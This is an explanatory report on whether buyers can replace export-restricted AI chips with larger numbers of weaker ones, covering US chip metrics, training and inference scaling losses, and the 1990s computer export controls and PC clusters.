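# Replacing restricted AI chips with larger numbers of weaker ones

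## How AI chips are measured and where a limit can be set

Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and administers export controls, has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Its rules mostly set a per-chip limit, so a chip above a certain performance needs permission to go to China regardless of how many are ordered. Large AI systems run on thousands of chips, so a buyer who cannot get the best ones can try to reach the same total computing power with a larger number of weaker ones. This is known as quantity substitution. The computer export controls of the 1990s ran into the same problem. The main alternative to a per-chip limit is a fleet-level cap, which limits the total computing power that a buyer, cluster or country may acquire or hold.

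An export licence is a government's permission for a particular sale or shipment abroad. Under a presumption of denial, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refuses the licence unless the applicant shows good reason for an exception. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application without that presumption. After the October 2023 rules, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University expected BIS to deny an application to send Nvidia's H100 chip to China. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's later H200 and comparable chips to case-by-case review, with conditions.

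### What the chips do

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor specialised for doing many simple calculations in parallel. An AI model consists largely of billions of numbers called weights, and most of the work of building or running it is multiplying those weights by other numbers and adding up the results. The usual reference chip is the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts its release price at $34,000. Analysts still use the H100 as a unit for counting AI chips, although newer chips are considerably faster.

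Training sets a model's weights. The developer runs examples through the model, measures the error in the output, works out how a small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes the changes and repeats. One chip would take far too long to train a large model, so developers spread the job over thousands, giving each a share of the examples or a part of the model. The chips must keep exchanging results, so training needs fast links between chips as well as fast arithmetic.

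Inference is the use of a finished model, for instance to answer a question. It has two phases, and *GPU Inference Performance* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, describes their bottlenecks as opposite. In the first phase, prefill, the chip reads the prompt. Because the whole prompt is available from the start, the chip can process it in parallel, and speed depends mainly on computing power. In the second phase, decode, the model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the one before, and the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again for each one. Speed therefore depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read and write its attached memory. The research firm SemiAnalysis makes the same point about decode in its benchmarks of Nvidia and AMD chips.

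By a rough calculation, a single H100 running a model of 70 billion weights for one user would leave its arithmetic units idle more than 99 per cent of the time while it reads the weights from memory. Stored at 8 bits each, the weights fill 70 gigabytes. The online tutorial *Memory* gives the H100's memory bandwidth as 3,350 gigabytes per second, so reading all the weights once takes about 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token is a multiplication and an addition per weight, or 140 billion operations. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) uses a rating for the H100 that works out at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and at that speed the arithmetic takes 0.07 milliseconds.

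When the same chip reads a prompt of 1,000 tokens, one pass through the weights serves all 1,000. The memory still needs about 21 milliseconds, but the arithmetic takes about 71, so computing power becomes the bottleneck. In decode, operators can narrow the gap between memory time and arithmetic time by batching, which means generating answers for many users in the same pass. They cannot always close it, because each user's conversation adds data that the chip has to store and fetch.

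Comparing Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips comes close to a controlled test of how memory affects performance. According to Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from an investment firm, the H200 uses the H100's die with more and faster memory but no extra arithmetic speed, and it delivers up to 1.9 times the throughput on a 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama model. The 1.9 figure is a best case, and some of the gain probably comes from the memory's larger capacity, which allows larger batches, rather than its speed. Still, a chip's arithmetic rating leaves out memory improvements that a company running models would pay for.

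### Measuring one chip

The US rules measure speed by total processing performance (TPP). To find it, one takes the chip's rated speed, in trillions of operations per second, for each number format it supports, multiplies each speed by the length of the format in bits, and keeps the highest product. For the H100:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or about 15,800

The 16-bit format gives almost the same score, since the H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second at that length and 990 × 16 is 15,840. Epoch AI notes that, as a rule of thumb, halving the precision doubles a chip's throughput, so without multiplying by the bit length, the score would depend heavily on the format chosen. The law firm Baker McKenzie says TPP replaced a measure called "bits x TOPS" (TOPS being trillions of operations per second).

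TPP is a peak rating. Real workloads achieve only a share of it, called utilisation, which varies with the software, the job and the number of chips. TPP also doesn't measure memory, so the H100 and the H200, which differ in memory, have the same TPP.

Performance density is TPP divided by the total area, in square millimetres, of the chip's advanced logic dies. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. Logic dies do the calculating, and a finished package may contain several of them alongside stacks of memory. According to CSET, the area covers each whole logic die, including its memory caches, but not the separate memory stacks or any die with older, planar transistors. If two chips both have a TPP of 4,000, but one has 400 square millimetres of logic and the other has 800, their densities are 10 and 5. The denser chip probably comes from a newer manufacturing process and uses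 less electricity per operation.

A density limit affects how well large numbers of weaker chips can replace restricted ones. With a limit on TPP alone, a designer could use the best available process to make a small chip that stays under the limit, and a buyer could order many of them without losing much energy efficiency. A density limit would restrict that chip but could still allow an old, inefficient one with the same TPP. The October 2023 rule uses both measures together.

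Two other measures describe how fast data moves. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between a chip and its memory. The January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines it as "total DRAM bandwidth", summed over memory both inside and outside the chip's package. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can exchange data with other chips. The legal definition sums the rate in both directions over all the chip's inputs and outputs, excluding traffic to other chips in the same package. Low memory bandwidth slows decode most, and low interconnect bandwidth slows any job that many chips share. The choice of measure also affects what manufacturers build. The 2022 controls included interconnect speed, Nvidia designed chips for China that stayed below that limit, and BIS dropped the criterion a year later.

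### Adding up a fleet

Companies and countries own different kinds of chips, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. To do this, You et al. divide each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and add up the results. Amazon's Trainium2, for example, has about two thirds of the H100's rated speed, so roughly 1.5 of them equal one H100. For two campuses in Indiana and Mississippi that Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic, You et al. estimate a total of about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in January 2026, or some 870,000 H100-equivalents.

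No export control kept Anthropic from buying Nvidia's chips, yet it relies heavily on a larger number of weaker ones, Amazon's Trainium2. Cost is a likely reason. You et al. cite an estimate that each Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, while an H100 sells for more than $20,000. Large numbers of weaker chips are evidently workable for frontier AI. But the Trainium2 is only a third slower than the H100, and Amazon could choose any manufacturer in the world to make it, so the case is weak evidence about chips that are several times slower or made in worse factories.

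Like TPP, H100-equivalents don't count memory, so an H200 counts as exactly one H100 despite its advantage in decode. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposed an index that includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combined this index with sales data and found that capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. A government that caps a total therefore has to choose its unit carefully, because a cap counted in 8-bit operations would leave a buyer free to improve the fleet's memory.

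### Where a limit can apply

The smallest unit is the die, followed by the package and then the circuit board, which carries one or more packages. According to CSET, US rules require the exporter to calculate TPP and density at the highest level of integration, up to and including the board. A maker cannot avoid the limits by splitting a fast chip into four slow dies inside one package, or by mounting several slow packages on one board, because the parts count as a single device.

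Boards are installed in servers, and servers are grouped into clusters, with a network fast enough for them to share one job. The export rules largely stop adding up chip performance at these levels. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) covers a computer under entry 4A090 of the control list if any one of its chips meets the limit. One H100 in a server is enough to trigger the entry, but a thousand chips that each fall below the limit are not, however the owner connects them. An older entry, 4A003, does measure whole computers, and assemblies designed to combine processors, but it uses a different metric and applies to the machine as shipped. The rules also restrict exports for use in supercomputers. None of these provisions keeps a running total of the computing power a buyer acquires.

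A limit could instead apply to a company. Since October 2023, US controls have covered the foreign subsidiaries of firms headquartered in China, which restricts who may buy chips but does not cap how much they may buy. A cap would require a definition of a company's computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* distinguishes the computing power a developer uses from what it owns, and the two can differ widely because developers also rent computing power. CSET observed that the 2023 rules still allowed Chinese firms to rent advanced chips from cloud providers, including American ones.

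The highest level at which a limit can be set is the country. Country totals can be estimated, but not precisely. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China makes itself. Epoch AI also estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total. Anyone enforcing a national cap would have to deal with this uncertainty. The January 2026 rule on the H200 avoids part of the difficulty by limiting legal shipments, which the exporter can document, to half of the computing power that the same product has supplied to US customers.

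### If the number of chips is free

A fleet's useful computing power is roughly a product of three things:

number of chips × rated speed per chip × utilisation

A per-chip limit caps the performance of each chip but not the number a buyer can use. With a ceiling of 4,800, the main TPP threshold in the US rules, a chip just below the line has about 30 per cent of the H100's rating, so matching 100,000 H100s on paper takes about 330,000 of them. Substitution also requires more electricity and networking and lowers utilisation. The paper figure leaves out these effects, which determine how much the limit restrains buyers. The limit might only raise the price of a given amount of computing. It might also put the largest projects out of reach, either because costs grow fast enough with the number of chips or because the supply of weaker chips runs out first.

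Whether weaker chips can replace restricted ones depends on where the weaker chips come from, and public debate often confuses two situations. In one, the buyer imports sub-threshold chips, whose rated performance is below the level at which the exporter needs a licence. Nvidia designed its H20 to stay below that level. Because Nvidia could use the world's best factories, the law determined the chip's quality, while the number sold depended on demand and on how long Washington allowed the sales.

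In the other situation, a country builds large systems from its own chips, which are weaker than the best but still powerful enough to be restricted under the rules. One example is the Ascend 910C, from the Chinese company Huawei. It performs 780 to 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to You et al. Multiplying that by 16 gives a TPP of about 12,500 to 12,800, which is about four fifths of the H100's and more than two and a half times the US threshold of 4,800. An American company would need a licence to sell such a chip to China.

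Huawei needs no American licence to sell the 910C at home, so the controls have to target production. CSET explains that under the 2023 rules, a Chinese firm that has used US design software needs a licence before it can send a controlled chip's design to a foreign manufacturer such as Taiwan's TSMC. Other controls restrict memory and factory equipment. Before the rules tightened, Huawei relied on TSMC for its logic dies and on imports for its memory, according to You and colleagues. The supply of domestic chips is therefore limited by manufacturing capacity, and a lower TPP threshold for exports would not affect a 910C that a Chinese factory can already make.

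## What is lost when many weak chips replace fewer strong ones

In April 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, whether American companies should sell AI chips to China. Huang thought China could manage without the best chips. He called AI "a parallel computing problem" and asked why China could not combine four or ten times as many chips, given its cheap energy and its empty data centres that already have power. He argued that American firms need efficient chips because they are short of electricity, but that a country with plenty of it has no reason to care about performance per watt.

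Patel objected that weaker chips also have slower memory. Huang replied that Huawei is a networking company and could link its chips together, as Nvidia does with the 72 chips of its NVL72 system. When Patel put Huawei's Ascend 910C at a half to a third of Nvidia's H200, Huang said the Chinese "use twice as many". He described chips from China's 7-nanometre process as "essentially Hopper", the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, and said developers had trained most of today's models on Hopper. He thought that better algorithms save far more computing than better transistors do, and that China had long ago passed the amount of computing needed for the models that worried Patel, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which finds security holes in software.

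Patel didn't accept that there was any such threshold. He argued that more computing trains a better model or runs more copies of it, and that a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. He also doubted that China could make enough chips, which is a separate question from how well they work together. The Internet Governance Project, a policy research group, sided with Huang and cited a Chinese programme that links data-rich eastern provinces to western ones with cheap energy. The programme lowers the price of electricity but does little to help thousands of chips work on one job.

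A week after the interview, ChinaTalk replied with a newsletter article, *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, which compared two imaginary countries that each own the equivalent of 2 million H100s. Nvidiana has about 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest, tightly connected in a handful of data centres. Huaweiopolis has about 7 million, nearly all of them older or built for inference. ChinaTalk argued that only Nvidiana could train the next generation of frontier models and that more chips would not close the gap. Its reasons were numerical precision, memory bandwidth and network bandwidth.

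Counting chips in H100-equivalents, which are based on 8-bit speed, undervalues newer chips that can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, but Huaweiopolis could make up that difference with even more chips. Memory bandwidth also adds up across a fleet, and weaker chips are not always short of it. ChinaTalk puts the 910C's memory bandwidth at 3.2 terabytes per second, close to the H100's 3.35, while the 910C has only about four fifths of the H100's arithmetic speed. The 910C therefore has more memory bandwidth per operation than the H100, so these figures don't imply that a large part of Huaweiopolis's arithmetic capacity would sit idle waiting for memory.

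Low network bandwidth is harder to make up for by adding chips, because extra chips create extra traffic. However, the Huaweiopolis example overstates the disadvantage of weaker chips, because part of its handicap comes from having its few frontier chips scattered over several clusters.

### From rated speed to useful computing power

Of the three factors in a fleet's useful computing power (number of chips, rated speed and utilisation), the two sides are arguing about the last. For training, engineers measure utilisation by counting the tokens a chip gets through. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard definition:

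utilisation = tokens per second × operations per token ÷ rated operations per second

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to run the model forwards and four to work out the corrections. Meta's Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights, so each token requires about 2.4 trillion operations. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta achieved 41 per cent utilisation on about 16,000 H100s, or about 170 tokens per second for each chip, compared with about 400 at full utilisation.

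Chips a third as fast can replace strong ones at three to one only if utilisation stays the same. If it falls from 41 to 35 per cent, replacing 10,000 strong chips takes about 35,000 weak ones rather than 30,000, and the extra 5,000 lower utilisation a little further. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) estimate in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* that once the network is the bottleneck, utilisation typically falls in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so doubling the fleet adds roughly 60 to 70 per cent to its output. If the bottleneck is the delay on each message, doubling the fleet adds nothing.

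Software can affect utilisation more than the number of chips does. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, SemiAnalysis, 2025) reports that utilisation in one training job on 128 H100s rose from 34 to 54 per cent during 2024, purely because Nvidia improved its software. Training another model on about 2,000 H100s instead of 64 lowered utilisation by less than one percentage point in 16-bit training, and from 38.1 to 35.5 per cent in 8-bit training. A buyer who moves to an unfamiliar chip with immature software could easily lose more from the software than from the larger number of chips.

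### Dividing one training run among thousands of chips

In each training step, the chips compute a gradient from a batch of text. The gradient gives the direction and size of the change to make to every weight. Developers divide this work among the chips in several ways at once, and each way produces a different pattern of data traffic between them.

In data parallelism, every group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The groups combine their gradients before each update. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that each group has to receive about two numbers per weight in every step, almost regardless of how many groups there are. For Llama 3, with 128 groups of 128 chips, this is about 13 gigabytes per chip at two bytes per number. An H100's 400-gigabit network link carries that in about a quarter of a second, while the whole step takes about six seconds.

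If Meta had instead used three times as many groups of chips, each chip with a third of the speed and a third of the link bandwidth, the arithmetic would still take six seconds. The exchange would take three quarters of a second, much of which could overlap with the arithmetic. Data parallelism by itself would therefore lose fairly little speed.

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a block of the model's layers, and the data passes from one block to the next like a car on an assembly line. Chips late in the line wait for the first piece to arrive, and chips early in the line run out of work before the last piece has left. With the simplest schedule, the idle share of the time is:

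(stages − 1) ÷ (stages − 1 + pieces)

Each group's share of the batch is cut into pieces, so tripling the number of groups leaves each with a third as many pieces. Llama 3's largest batches held about 2,000 sequences of text, or 16 for each of the 128 groups. A pipeline of 16 stages with 16 pieces would be idle 48 per cent of the time under the simplest schedule. If the same batch were split among three times as many groups, each would have five or six pieces and be idle about 75 per cent of the time. Better schedules cut the idle time drastically, and one eliminates it, but it needs at least 31 pieces for 16 stages and about twice the memory. Meta saw a mild version of this effect when its utilisation fell from 43 per cent on 8,000 chips to 41 per cent on 16,000, because each group had a smaller share of the same batch.

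A buyer could avoid thin shares by splitting the model over more chips instead. One method, tensor parallelism, divides matrix multiplications among chips, which must combine their results after every one or two multiplications. Developers usually keep this communication inside a single server, where the links are fastest. If it takes 24 weak chips to match a server of eight strong ones, some of the traffic has to run between servers. Models made up of many specialised parts, called experts, need further exchanges in every layer when the experts sit on different chips.

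Chips take longer to exchange data when they are farther apart. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Meta's largest training network, a message takes 7 times as long to reach another rack as it does to travel within one, and 30 times as long to reach another building. These delays add up when messages are small and frequent. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), an account of training the Apertus model on a Swiss supercomputer, describes a "communication wall" that became the main bottleneck. After much tuning, the system kept about 80 per cent of its efficiency when the engineers went from 32 chips to 4,096.

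Without a good network, the losses are far larger. *FCDP* (2026) reports that the same 16 chips trained a model of 10 billion weights at 14.1 samples per second over a fast network and 2.4 over ordinary 10-gigabit Ethernet. One bad connection can slow the whole job, because every chip waits for the slowest. In *TRANSIT* (2026), cutting a single server's link from 400 to 100 gigabits per second halved the speed of a job on 64 H100s.

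ChinaTalk warns that slow links between chips could make updates arrive out of step and cause training to fail. That can happen if the chips continue without waiting for each other. In most large training runs the chips do wait, so slow links make training take longer but don't change the result.

### The limit on useful batch size

A larger batch would give every chip more to do between exchanges. But the point of a batch is to estimate the gradient, and after a while the estimate is good enough that more examples hardly improve it. Researchers call that point the critical batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use an approximation from 2018:

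progress per step = maximum progress ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size)

The noise scale measures how much the gradient varies between examples. When the batch size equals the noise scale, a step makes half of the maximum progress. A batch three times as large makes three quarters of the maximum, so the developer uses three times the arithmetic for one and a half times the progress. The utilisation figure doesn't reflect this loss, because every chip was busy.

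Later work suggests that the limit is looser than this formula implies, which would help the buyer of many weak chips. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured the critical batch size directly on models of 1 and 7 billion weights and found that it starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off. By starting with small batches and enlarging them during the run, the researchers trained the smaller model with 43 per cent fewer steps and a slightly better result. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), the older noise-scale method can underestimate the useful batch size by orders of magnitude. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) cites evidence that the critical batch size grows mainly with the amount of training data, so the largest runs should tolerate the largest batches.

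Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled the network, memory, delays and batch limit together to estimate how large a three-month training run could get before utilisation fell below 80 per cent of what a lone chip achieves. For H100s the limit was about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, which would take several million chips. For the older and slower A100 it was slightly higher, at 3 × 10²⁸. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* attributes this to arithmetic speed growing faster than memory and network bandwidth from the A100 to the H100. A weaker chip can therefore be easier to combine if its links are fast relative to its arithmetic speed. For the much older V100, however, the limit was about a tenth of the A100's.

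The model also has a hard ceiling. Every step has to pass through all the layers forwards and backwards, and each layer involves a minimum delay. Bigger models need more steps, and eventually the steps no longer fit into three months:

largest number of weights = training time × batch size ÷ (80 × layers × delay)

With a delay of 9 microseconds, 120 layers and a batch of 4 million tokens, the ceiling is about 400 trillion weights, or 2 × 10³¹ training operations. The formula doesn't include the number of chips, so adding more can't raise the ceiling. But a three-month run on 10,000 H100s at Meta's utilisation takes about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is far below this ceiling and several hundred times below the point where utilisation begins to fall.

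Developers are also finding ways to train with less bandwidth. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind method for training across distant data centres with weaker connections between them. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI judged it feasible to spread a 10-gigawatt training run over dozens of sites thousands of kilometres apart. These proposals support Huang only up to a point, because the large blocks of chips they join still have fast internal links.

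### Failures

The 2024 model assumes that chips never break. In practice, a conventional training run stops whenever one chip fails, and all the chips have to restart from the last saved copy. Meta recorded 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, about one every three hours, and attributed about 78 per cent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives the cluster's size as 16,384 H100s. Automated recovery kept the cluster doing useful training more than 90 per cent of the time.

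Salpekar and colleagues report newer figures from Meta, where a run on about 32,000 chips had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. With eight chips to a server, that is about 40 per cent fewer interruptions per chip than during Llama 3's training. The run lost only 3 to 5 per cent of its time.

According to the same paper, the time between failures falls to 18 minutes at around 100,000 chips, while simple proportion from the 32,000-chip run would give about 50. Restarting also takes longer, up to 10 minutes, partly because so many connections have to be set up again. A 10-minute restart leaves 8 minutes in every 18 for training, or 44 per cent.

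Beyond that size, adding chips can make a run slower. If failures keep rising in proportion to the number of chips and each stops the run for 10 minutes, total output peaks at about 90,000 chips. At 180,000, the next failure happens just as the restart finishes, so the run makes no progress. Meta's engineers avoided this by dividing the chips into groups, each with its own copy of the model, so that healthy groups could keep training while a broken one recovered. In a test with 98,000 chips, this cut the lost time to 3 minutes per failure and raised useful training time to 80 per cent. The barrier was therefore largely a software problem, but a buyer who replaces strong chips with weak ones reaches it with less total computing power.

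### 10,000 strong chips against 30,000 weaker ones

The example below compares Nvidia's A100 and H100, which are a realistic pair. The A100 has slightly less than a third of the H100's 16-bit speed. It is also Nvidia's own 7-nanometre chip, so Huang's "essentially Hopper" is a generous description of that process, although the 910C gets close to the H100 by putting two dies in one package. The speeds and bandwidths below come from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's specifications, and the failure rates come from Meta's two runs.

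| | 10,000 H100s | 30,000 A100s |
|---|---|---|
| Rated 16-bit speed, operations per second | 9.9 × 10¹⁸ | 9.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Total memory bandwidth, petabytes per second | 34 | 47 |
| Network links, one per chip | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Total network bandwidth, terabytes per second | 500 | 750 |
| Servers of eight chips | 1,250 | 3,750 |
| Power for the chips alone | 7 MW | 12 MW |
| Time between interruptions, if equally reliable | 5 to 8 hours | 1.7 to 2.8 hours |

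The A100s have more total bandwidth of both kinds, but the owner has to buy, install and maintain three times as many links and correspondingly more switches. At four servers to a rack, the A100s fill about 940 racks instead of about 310. Power rises by about 70 per cent, or 5 megawatts, which costs about $2.2 million a year at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is small beside the $200 million or more that 10,000 H100s would cost, so Huang is right about electricity at this scale, even if the energy isn't free. If each weak chip drew as much power as an H100, the total would be 21 megawatts.

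The row on interruptions understates how often the A100s would be interrupted. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a finding that H100s run twice as long between failures as A100s. If so, a cluster of 30,000 A100s would stop every 50 to 80 minutes. Still, Meta lost no more than 5 per cent of its time to interruptions on a cluster of about this size, and even twice as many failures would leave around 90 per cent of the time for training.

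Meta's utilisation fell by about a twentieth when it went from 8,000 to 16,000 chips. If each doubling has the same effect, trebling the number of chips lowers utilisation by about 7 per cent. With the extra downtime included, the weaker fleet would deliver something like 85 to 90 per cent of the stronger one's useful computing power on a single training run, so the buyer would need perhaps 35,000 chips instead of 30,000. This is a crude estimate, and it assumes a network and software as good as Meta's.

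*Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (Go, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect of a poorer network. It compares 64 H100s with 32 H200s, which have more memory, over links of only 100 gigabits per second between servers. The H100 cluster had twice the computing power and, as expected, performed better on smaller models. On large models with heavy traffic, the 32 H200s could match or beat it when engineers arranged the work so that most exchanges stayed within a server. In those cases, the larger cluster in effect wasted half of its computing power.

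Cluster size matters as much as the replacement ratio. At Huang's upper figure of ten weak chips for each strong one, replacing 10,000 strong chips would take 100,000 weak ones, and at that size conventional recovery leaves 44 per cent of the time for training. Replacing 100,000 strong chips at three for one would take 300,000 weak ones, far more than were used in the largest run in Meta's published failure data.

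### Which work suits many weak chips

Weak chips substitute best for strong ones when serving many independent users. An operator puts a copy of the model on each chip or small group of chips and assigns each user to one copy. The copies don't need to communicate, so their output adds up, and a failure interrupts only the users on one copy. When generating text is the bottleneck, the 30,000 A100s might serve more users than the 10,000 H100s, because they have about 40 per cent more memory bandwidth in total. The main condition is that the model fits into the memory of a small group of chips. The million automated hackers that Patel worries about would be copies of a finished model, which weak chips can run if there are enough of them.

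Small experiments also run well on weak chips, for a similar reason. A laboratory can compare a hundred variants of a training method by running them at the same time on separate sets of chips. Each experiment needs three times as many weak chips or takes three times as long, but none uses anywhere near enough chips for communication and failures to become serious problems.

Weaker chips are hardest to substitute in a single very large training run, and the difficulty grows with the size of the run. A developer can use fewer chips for longer, but Epoch AI notes that training runs rarely exceed six months because hardware and methods go out of date in the meantime.

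Weaker chips also make it harder to give a single user very fast responses. A single H100 reads the earlier model of 70 billion weights from memory in 21 milliseconds. Eight H100s in one server can each read an eighth of it in 2.6 milliseconds. They must also combine results about 160 times per token, twice for each of 80 layers. Each exchange takes 10 microseconds, which adds 1.6 milliseconds in total, so the user gets about 240 tokens per second.

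If each chip has a third of the memory bandwidth, reading the weights equally fast takes 24 chips, which no longer fit into one eight-chip server. If combining results between servers takes 30 microseconds instead of 10, the exchanges add 4.8 milliseconds per token and the speed drops to about 135 tokens per second. More chips would shorten the reading time but not the exchanges, so this user can never get much beyond 200 tokens per second. Huang says demand for such speed is growing. He told Patel that Nvidia had added the technology of Groq, a maker of fast inference chips, because some customers will now pay more for quicker answers even when the data centre produces fewer of them.

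## Clusters of ordinary computers and the export controls of the 1990s

People could replace restricted computers with larger numbers of weaker ones long before AI chips existed. In the 1990s, an American company needed a licence to send a computer above a certain performance limit to countries such as China, Russia and India, where the military might use it to design weapons, simulate nuclear explosions or break codes. The limit applied to each computer separately. By the end of the decade, engineers were combining personal computers and network equipment that anyone could buy into systems that exceeded it.

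### Rating a single computer

The rules measured a computer by its composite theoretical performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a measure the Commerce Department adopted in 1991. Like TPP, it was a peak rating, which exporters calculated from the processors' design without running a program. A machine with several processors scored slightly less than the sum of their ratings. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress, gives ratings of 6,500 MTOPS for Intel's Itanium chip and 190,000 for a server with 32 of them. Engineers had designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, while most new desktop computers in 2004 were rated between 6,000 and 12,000.

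In 1992, the department required a licence for any computer above 195 MTOPS, and in 1994 it raised the limit to 1,500. From January 1996, the limit depended on the destination. Buyers in Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, while those in countries such as Iran and Libya could get almost nothing. Tier 3, a group of 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel, fell between these extremes. It had one limit for civilian buyers and a lower one for military buyers.

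The 1996 limits below come from *Export Controls* (2000) by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates government programmes for Congress. Later values come from McLoughlin and Fergusson, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002) and the White House's *Statement by the Deputy Press Secretary* (2002). The Bureau of Export Administration was later renamed BIS.

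| Date | Tier 3 civilian limit (MTOPS) | Tier 3 military limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in six years because officials tried to keep it just above what mass-market computers could do. In August 2000, according to GAO, the fastest mass-market processor was rated at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. The government expected eight-processor machines of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available by early 2001, so it set the limit at 28,000. The 2002 limit of 190,000 equalled the rating of the 32-processor Itanium server. If the limit had stayed at 7,000, many ordinary desktop computers would have needed a licence by 2004.

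This method based the limit more on the market than on military risk. The law required the president to report on all significant military uses that a higher limit would allow. GAO found that the August 2000 report covered only 22 of the 172 known military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. In *Export Controls* (2002), GAO again asked for a more thorough analysis, this time of the increase to 190,000 MTOPS.

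### A fast system from ordinary parts

The Beowulf cluster, a well-known kind, consists of ordinary personal computers on a local network, usually running the free operating system Linux. The programmer divides the problem into parts. Each computer works on its own part in its own memory and sends messages to the others when they need its results. GAO printed photographs of a cluster at Clemson University in South Carolina and another at a research centre in India, a Tier 3 country.

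On paper, a buyer could reach the limit with eight processors of 3,500 MTOPS each, which add up to 28,000. GAO warned that such sums leave out the time a cluster spends distributing tasks and exchanging results, but engineers had already built much larger systems. In May 1999, an advisory committee to the Commerce Department reported clusters of readily available components rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, ten times the civilian limit for Tier 3 at the time.

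Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, confirmed the figure in February 2000. It estimated that clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers, and that joining the computers added only 10 to 30 per cent to their cost. Running a cluster was harder than building one, because without a vendor's software the staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data by hand. The laboratory thought this would be less of a problem in India and China, where skilled labour was plentiful and cheap.

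The controls hardly affected these clusters. Lindahl's *Fact Sheet on Export Controls on High Performance Computers* (2001), a message to other cluster builders, pointed out that a ready-made software package for Beowulf clusters needed no licence, although Iraq could use it to build a machine above the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) explains that a cluster joined by Ethernet, the standard local network, is rated only by its fastest computer, and says this was also the practice under the earlier MTOPS rules.

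### Whether the controls could hold

The Commerce and Defense departments twice asked outside researchers to examine the controls. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) concluded that governments could not effectively control the export of some computers. It also predicted that machines above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997, and the Bureau of Export Administration later acknowledged that this was correct.

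The second study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), started from three conditions that must hold for export controls to be effective. There must be problems of great importance to national security that can't be solved properly without high-performance computers. Countries of concern must have the scientific and military means to work on them. And the computers must have features that make them controllable.

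The paper found the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". Faster processors, better links between them and the ability to network small systems to solve large problems had all helped weaken the controls. There were many military applications, but few met all three conditions strongly. The paper didn't establish which countries could use high-performance computers for which purposes, because the US security agencies had answered few of its authors' questions.

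GAO was harsher in December 2000, calling the export control system "ineffective" because it could not prevent countries of concern from linking uncontrolled computers into clusters above the limit. The two conclusions are compatible. Goodman and his colleagues asked whether any machines were still worth withholding, while GAO asked whether withholding machines kept those countries from getting computing power.

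GAO also collected 12 ideas for improving the controls, most of which did nothing about clusters. Counting processors instead of MTOPS would still have applied to one machine at a time. Rating a computer by the number of processors it could hold would have stopped buyers from filling empty sockets later, but not from joining several computers together. Restricting network equipment would have addressed clustering directly, but manufacturers around the world made switches and interface cards, and the computer industry thought only some expensive proprietary equipment could be controlled.

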